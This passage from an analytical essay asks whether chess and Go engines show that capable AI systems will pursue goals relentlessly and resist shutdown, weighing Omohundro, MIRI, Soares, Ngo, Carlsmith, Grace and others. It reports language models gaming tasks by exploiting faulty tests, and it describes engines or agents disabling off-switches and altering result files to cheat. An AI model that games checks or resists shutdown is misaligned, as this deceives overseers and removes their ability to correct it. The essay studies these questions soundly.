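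The smallest increase was in the OLMo 3 pair, where the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models with such training. The next smallest was 56%, between DeepSeek V3 and R1.

This is the best evidence in these studies that training makes models pursue a score by unwanted means. But the same training makes models more competent, and some ways of gaming a task require competence. The researchers note that some earlier models struggled to make any progress in complicated settings such as data entry, so they never got far enough to game them. Part of the average 301% increase on the coding tasks may have come from greater skill.

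The other five settings are more informative, because withholding a link or choosing a wrong answer takes very little skill. The average increase in those settings was 43%, which suggests that training changed what the models tended to do as well as what they could do. Training could also explain the much larger increase on coding tasks, since the developers trained the models on many coding problems. A model that learned to exploit faulty tests during training would be most likely to do it again with similar tests. This habit would partly carry over to other kinds of task, but it would not amount to a general desire for high scores.

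Giving a model more time to reason can also raise its competence, without further training. All six models the researchers tested this way gamed the tasks more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but the effect was weak. In three cases the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the gaming. The two Claude models gamed the tasks as much or more with no reasoning at all. If competence alone brought relentless pursuit of a score, we would expect a clearer pattern, although extra reasoning adds only a little competence on tasks this easy.

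Gaming depended heavily on instructions. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, gaming became less common in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rarely did it anyway. In the sales task, it almost disappeared. A model pursuing its quota at any cost would have ignored the instruction, so much of the behaviour looks more like a misreading of the user's request. The instruction had less effect on the coding problems, and users can't forbid exploits they haven't thought of.

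Training can also reduce unwanted persistence. In *Just Do It!?*, models trained specifically to operate computers were less likely to persist in this way than general-purpose models. OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview persisted in 73.3% of cases, compared with the average of 80.8%. What a model learns to pursue seems to depend on what its training rewards. None of these studies shows a model acquiring a goal just because it became more capable.

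Properly separating the two causes would require training two copies of a model to the same skill level, one on problems with sound tests and one on problems with tests it can cheat. If both copies cheated on new tasks more than before training, competence or reasoning in general would be a likely cause. If only the copy trained with faulty tests did, the cause would be what its training had rewarded.

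## Arguments from game engines to general agents

One of the best-known arguments about AI risk concerns an imaginary chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. When he presented the paper at a conference in 2008, he said that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

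The argument is that a robot that wants to play chess should keep people from turning it off, because it can't play while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same logic to changes in the robot's goal. The robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

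Omohundro's argument depends heavily on his definition of an intelligent system, which in the talk is one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot that fits this definition already knows what a plug does and can act on that knowledge. Its goal also covers future games, whereas Stockfish searches only the current game.

The robot must also count being off as a bad outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a separate premise: if a goal takes time to reach, an early shutdown makes success less likely by definition, but the agent still has to count that as a loss. Suppose a programmer added the off-switch to a chess engine's game tree. The engine's position is worth +0.6, and there is a 10% chance that the operator will switch it off. The engine can prevent this by using a move, which lowers the value of its position to +0.5.

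If the programmer scores a shutdown as a loss, ignoring the switch is worth 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.44, so the engine uses its move to disable the switch. If a shutdown counts as a draw, ignoring the switch is worth 0.54 and the engine plays on. In a losing position, an engine that scores a shutdown as a draw would switch itself off if it could, much as Murphy's program paused Tetris. Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on how the programmer scores a shutdown.

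Jan Broersen of Utrecht University replied in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). He argues that designers decide what a chess program searches through, and that its goal has no meaning outside that search space. More computing power can't lead the program to a strategy that the space doesn't contain. He thinks the objection that someone could enlarge the space begs the question. If we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, he writes, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

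After that concession, the two hardly disagree about the logic. Omohundro describes a machine that plans in the whole world, and Broersen denies that any existing chess program is such a machine. Broersen is right about Stockfish, but he goes too far when he says that a program by definition cannot win by means outside its game. The evolved tic-tac-toe network won by crashing its opponents' programs, using only legal moves and without planning to.

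Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon imagined a superintelligent Go player and asked why people expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or to realise that it can't win while switched off, but never to reflect that killing everyone would be bad. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the player could consider that thought but would reject it as false. To an agent that values only Go wins, killing everyone is neutral unless it changes the number of wins. Real Go programs such as KataGo can't help settle this because they have no way to represent a bank or a moral principle.

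### The argument of *The Problem*

MIRI's case doesn't require a chess program to do anything outside chess. It can be set out in five premises.

1. To complete long, complicated tasks in a world full of surprises, a system needs general skill at overcoming obstacles and a disposition to keep pursuing its objective.
2. A system with both is goal-oriented, so solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour.
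3. Stockfish already behaves like this in chess. It always plays to win, changes its plans when an opponent interferes, and plans around obstacles that haven't yet appeared.
4. A superintelligent AI could solve long problems anywhere in the world, so it would behave like this in the world at large.
5. People who try to change its goals or switch it off are obstacles to almost any goal it might have, so it would try to get past them.

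MIRI argues separately that current training methods would give such a system the wrong goals, and that this combination would be lethal.

The third premise is an illustration, and the argument could do without it. The MIRI staff member who replied to *Chess bots do not have goals* said the chess example was meant to answer two objections that general readers often raise, that machines will never outdo people at thinking and that they will never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. Chess programs are "existence proofs" against both. If a program can do these things in a game with a certain number of variables, one could in principle do them in a game with a hundred times as many. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI suggest that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous.

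The example answers those objections, but it doesn't show how a general system would become competent. Stockfish can calculate exactly what position each legal move leads to, so it can always work out what an obstacle has changed. A system acting in the world has to learn what its actions do, and it may persist in the wrong direction where it has learned badly. Even KataGo, which had the exact rules of Go, failed to respond as its opponent surrounded its ring of stones. If the number of variables grew a hundredfold, they would also include some that nobody has written down.

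### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares of MIRI defends the first two premises at greater length in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He was replying to people who thought that language models had turned out not to want very much. He says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to talk as though it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

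On this definition, Soares finds it almost tautological that systems that succeed at long tasks tend to want things. A system that switched to a new target whenever something went wrong would rarely finish a large engineering project. He counts chess as a partial example, because a program that wins whatever moves you make is reliably steering the board towards checkmate.

One reader objected that a chess program does nothing if you flip over the board, swap the pieces or refuse to make its moves for it. Either such a program wants to win, in which case we can infer little from "wanting" about how a system behaves in the real world, or it doesn't, in which case a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

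The objection is sound if wanting is all or nothing, but Soares treats it as a matter of degree. His definition refers to a range of obstacles, and Stockfish overcomes only those that consist of legal moves. "Stockfish wants to win" is therefore incomplete without specifying which obstacles it covers. To learn whether a general system would resist a shutdown, we likewise need to know whether shutdowns are among the obstacles it has become good at overcoming, and its skill at long tasks doesn't settle that.

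Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on the post that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but thought that Soares overstated the connection. One of Soares's examples of a long task was writing a book series with a lot of foreshadowing. Christiano pointed out that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and then add hints while writing. Each of those steps is short. If most long tasks divide this way, a system could complete them without much stubbornness of its own, as long as something else keeps track of the plan.

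Tests of language-model agents provide some evidence on the premise. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from the hypothesis that abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and measures them with simple generated tests. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Soares would expect this, but a model that is better at everything would also score higher on both the simple tests and SWE-bench. The tests also measure how models adapt to obstacles within a task, not how they respond to people who interrupt it.

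Soares also claims, with less argument, that a system may pursue a target other than the one its training rewarded. Small game agents are better evidence for this than chess engines are. After researchers moved the coin, the CoinRun agent still overcame obstacles on its way to the end of the level.

A later review of the post accepts most of it but denies that it proves disaster likely, and describes three ways disaster could be avoided. An AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Its drive to finish could take an internal form that doesn't make betraying people attractive in new situations. Or people could avoid building systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Stockfish provides no evidence about the first possibility, because its search maximises only one thing.

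### From legal moves to the world

*Chess bots do not have goals* disputes the inference from how a program plays chess to how it would act in the world. Many different utility functions recommend the same legal moves, and most of them don't look like "trying to win" once other actions become possible. Omohundro's talk gives the example of a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its designers told it to make that number as large as possible, it could stop playing and increase the number directly.

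Three possible goals show how this works. Each assumes an engine that could reach its opponent's computer and the file of results.

| What the engine values | Legal moves | Slows the opponent's computer? | Falsifies the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate on the board | The same | Yes, if it helps | No |
| A recorded win | The same | Only if that is easier than falsifying | Yes |
| Checkmate against an undisturbed opponent | The same | No | No |

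Training on chess games can't favour one row over another, because the rows differ only in situations that never arise in the games. The post adds that any part of a network that dealt with the real world would not improve the network's chess, so it would be wasted in training.

The number of possible goals matters little for a network like Leela's, because its only input is a chess position and its outputs are about chess, so it has no behaviour outside chess to predict. It could have such behaviour only after someone attached new inputs and outputs, and the further training would then mostly determine what it did. Someone who expects trouble could reply that the first goal is the simplest and that training may favour simple functions, but simplicity matters little here for the same reasons.

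Search programs are different, because their explicit goal extends from the board to the world once someone supplies real-world actions and an accurate model of their consequences. If a programmer added these to Stockfish's game tree, the rule for checkmate would score the new continuations exactly as it scores the old ones, and the engine would slow its opponent's computer whenever that led to mate. Like Broersen's drone, this example supports MIRI's fourth premise more strongly for systems that contain an explicit search than for systems whose choices come from learned habits.

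The MIRI staff member thought that the post confused generality with the pursuit of goals, and attributed the safety of chess programs to their few possible outputs. The poster attributed it to narrow training, and expected a language model trained on chess to learn at most some tree-search routines, and no desire to win. The poster also argued that all training is narrow to some extent, because nobody can build a training environment as complex as the world. The staff member replied that companies are now buying virtual training environments on a large scale, and that nobody knows how realistic these must be before a system becomes dangerous.

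The poster's prediction about language models is probably too strong. In the comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models that had received reinforcement learning on reasoning more often gamed unrelated tasks, such as filling a sales quota. Narrow training can evidently change how a model behaves elsewhere. But this change falls far short of a desire to win, and the comparisons don't show how much a model would carry over from chess.

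Part of the exchange was about definitions. The poster calls a system "goal-oriented" if its utility function has a simple description that still predicts its behaviour when many more actions are available. The poster noted that MIRI's claim about superintelligence would be trivially true under a looser definition, on which any system that moves towards an outcome more than away from it is goal-oriented. The claim would then give no basis for forecasting what a superintelligence would do in the long run. MIRI's own definition lies between these two. It requires persistence but doesn't specify what the system must persist against.

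### A language model trained never to lose at chess

One reader of Soares's post imagined a model with broad knowledge of the world, able to output any text, and trained extremely hard never to lose at chess. Unlike a chess engine, it would not be limited to legal moves, and the reader thought it would probably find ways to avoid losing that had nothing to do with chess skill. A second reader expected the result to be an ordinary language model that was also very good at chess, unless its developers deliberately rewarded things like threatening opponents. A third pointed out that the easiest way never to lose is never to play, and the first reader conceded that the example was badly specified.

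Much would depend on how developers score the games. If a loss scores −1 and everything else scores 0, a model that loses 5% of its games averages −0.05, while a model that refuses to play averages 0. If a win also scores +1, playing scores better than refusing as long as the model wins more often than it loses. Counting a refusal as a loss removes the advantage of refusing, but the model could still avoid losses by altering the file that stores the position or by running Stockfish and copying its moves.

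Whether training would reinforce these tricks depends on what the model can reach. If it plays in a closed program that accepts only legal moves, nothing else it writes can affect the result, so training rewards only better chess, and the second reader is right. But if it plays through a command line that gives it access to the file, and successfully alters the file in one game out of 10,000, a million games would include about 100 such wins. Training would reinforce each of them, so the model would cheat more often, and the first reader's fear would start to come true.

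The incentive to cheat also depends on the opponent's strength. A model that wins 95% of its games against a weak opponent without cheating can gain at most 0.05 wins per game by cheating. Against Stockfish, it would win almost no games fairly, so each successful trick would gain it nearly a whole win.

A language model's general knowledge makes the first attempt to cheat much more likely, because the model can work out how its games are scored without finding a trick by accident. A chess engine would not gain this ability by getting better at chess. Still, a model that learned to alter one file might have acquired only a habit about that file. To find out whether it was pursuing wins by any available means, someone would have to remove the file and see whether the model looked for another way to cheat.

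### What an engine has and what it lacks

Several writers have tried to list what a system needs before it would seek power to reach its goals. The underlying idea is instrumental convergence, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains as the claim that certain goals help achieve a very wide range of others. The usual examples are survival and resources.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) breaks goal-directed agency into six traits, which an agent can have to different degrees. A fully goal-directed agent understands that it is part of the world (self-awareness). It considers many sequences of actions (planning) and chooses among them by their outcomes (consequentialism). It is sensitive to effects distant in space and time (scale), works as a whole towards the plan it judges best (coherence), and adapts as circumstances change (flexibility).

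Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that meet three conditions. The system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents what would happen if it gained or kept power over people. A strategically aware system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

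Carlsmith counts AlphaGo and AlphaZero as planners but says AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, because its model is limited to the Go board. The table combines the two lists and adds two items that both writers largely take for granted, an objective and a wide range of actions.

| Condition | Chess or Go engine with tree search |
|---|---|
| An objective | Yes: a fixed rule for scoring finished games |
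| Planning | Yes, over sequences of legal moves |
| Choosing by outcomes | Yes, within the game |
| Flexibility | Yes, since it searches again every turn |
| Coherence | Largely, though the network's policy and value outputs can disagree |
| Large scale | No: nothing after the end of the game counts |
| A model of itself | No |
| A model of people and the wider world | No |
| A wide range of actions | No: one legal move at a time |
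| Superhuman skill at tasks that bring power | No |

An engine meets the first four conditions better than people do but does not meet the last five at all. So a system can have some of these traits without the others, which someone who rated engines on a single scale of "agency" would miss.

Ngo thinks of agency as a set of abilities that a system must develop in training, and doubts that they arise without selection for them, however intelligent the system becomes. Game engines fit this view because they plan at a superhuman level without being self-aware. They don't test it, though, because a program that receives only board positions could not have learned about itself even if superhuman planning did tend to produce self-awareness.

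Ngo also sees pressure in the other direction. Training in complex and competitive environments rewards agents that plan over long periods, and customers will pay more for systems that work out how to do a job on their own. Developers who follow those incentives will create the conditions in the lower half of the table. In his view, a system that met all of them would still not necessarily seek power, because that also depends on its goal. A highly agentic system whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never do so.

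### Weak goals and short goals

Even a system with a wide range of actions and a model of the world may not pursue its goal the way a chess engine pursues checkmate. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the danger follows most clearly for utility maximisers, which evaluate everything by one consistent standard and take every opportunity to do better by it. No physical system can do the necessary calculations, so every real agent falls short of this ideal, and Grace calls such agents "pseudo-agents".

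A competent system can be far from fully goal-directed. Grace imagines a machine that follows a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough good rules, it could tidy a house reliably. It would not search for strange new ways to tidy the house, and it would be under no pressure to become more consistent, because it does not compare outcomes. She thinks buyers might often prefer this kind of system, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

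Game engines provide examples from both ends of her range. A policy network playing without search is much closer to the tidying machine, although Leela's does look ahead to some extent. Stockfish, within chess, is about as close to a utility maximiser as anything people have built. Both play far better than an ordinary club player, so we can't tell from strong play alone which kind of system we are looking at. But Stockfish is much the stronger of the two, which gives some support to MIRI's view that the highest levels of performance favour actively pursuing an outcome.

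*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related criticism, that arguments from instrumental convergence tend to assume a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal. Language models succeed because they adapt to each context, and their answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values. If general agents continue to come from language models, Stockfish is an unusual case to reason from. But a developer can give such a model one firm objective for a task, and it might then be fairly single-minded until the task ends.

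Grace also observes that a goal has to reach far into the future before it gives a system reason to take over the world. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess.

This holds for slow investments but not for quick ones. Suppose an engine could make itself ten times as fast but had to stop searching during the upgrade. If the upgrade took nine tenths of its remaining time, the engine would examine as many positions as it would have without upgrading. If the upgrade took less time, it would examine more. With three minutes left, an engine that could take over another computer in ten seconds would benefit from doing so. A short-term goal therefore rules out long efforts to gain power but leaves some reason for short ones.

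*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, bases its argument on the difference between short-term and long-term goals. They count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, along with designing a bridge or writing software to a specification, and reserve "long-term" for goals that need planning on the scale of taking over the world. They argue that people would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than all other AIs, because otherwise people assisted by AIs with short-term goals could compete with them.

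They doubt this for several reasons. The real world is chaotic, so even a much better forecaster soon does little better than a simple rule of thumb, as with the weather. Superhuman calculation helps in chess, where a sacrifice can depend on a huge tree of replies, but plans of that kind would be much less useful to someone running a company.

Agents are also hard to train on long-term goals. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting a useful reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a plan of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. They say AlphaZero had two advantages here: each chess position allows only a few moves, and a program can return to an earlier position and try another move.

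Finally, a system trained on short tasks has no obvious reason to acquire a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI that writes code and the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test that gets a low score today but gives it high scores later. They don't expect it to, because its training maximised the score on each task separately.

Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was still a leading example, and said that reinforcement learning had succeeded in little besides games. That claim is out of date, since developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming. Software can also be reset and run again, like a chess position, so their point about AlphaZero's advantages now applies to much of the work that people want automated. Their argument about chaos is less affected, but it doesn't show that long-term goals won't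 arise. A system could have such a goal without being especially good at achieving it.

Their disagreement with MIRI comes down to Christiano's point about foreshadowing. If people can divide a long project into short pieces and check each one, they have little need for a system that pursues the whole project by itself. If checking the pieces takes too long, or the important decisions are about how the pieces fit together, such a system will be more valuable, and people will probably build it.

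### Which premises engines can test

The claim that Stockfish behaves in a goal-oriented way within chess is the easiest to test, and the evidence supports it. KataGo shows that a superhuman program can lose its persistence in pursuing a goal in positions its training didn't cover. MIRI's description of relentless pursuit omits this.

Experiments on engines can partly test the claim that long tasks require persistent pursuit of an objective. A chess game takes dozens of moves against an opponent who interferes with every plan. Researchers can weaken the search, erase a network's information about future moves, or remove both, and measure how much strength is left. The results so far show that an engine can play well with little explicit pursuit and much better with more. Chess is a limited test, though, because it demands less persistence than a task like building a bridge. The rules never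 change and each position contains almost everything a player needs to know, so an engine that forgot its plan after every move would lose very little.

Results from ordinary game engines are not evidence about whether a system with wider abilities would pursue a goal in the wider world or treat its operators as obstacles, because the engines would behave the same way in either case.

Small agents could test these arguments better if experimenters added the missing conditions one at a time. The A2C agent that disabled its off-switch had received more reward for doing so throughout training, so it showed only that agents learn what training rewards. In a more informative experiment, the agent would learn in some levels that buttons disable hazards such as moving walls, and in others that the off-switch ends an episode early, but it would never encounter a button that disables the off-switch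 during training. The experimenters would then test it in a level with such a button. If MIRI's fifth premise is correct, an agent with enough skill will press the button the first time it sees it, while the argument in *Chess bots do not have goals* gives no reason to expect this. Experimenters would have to repeat the test with agents of different ability, because an agent that ignored the button might have failed to work out what it did.
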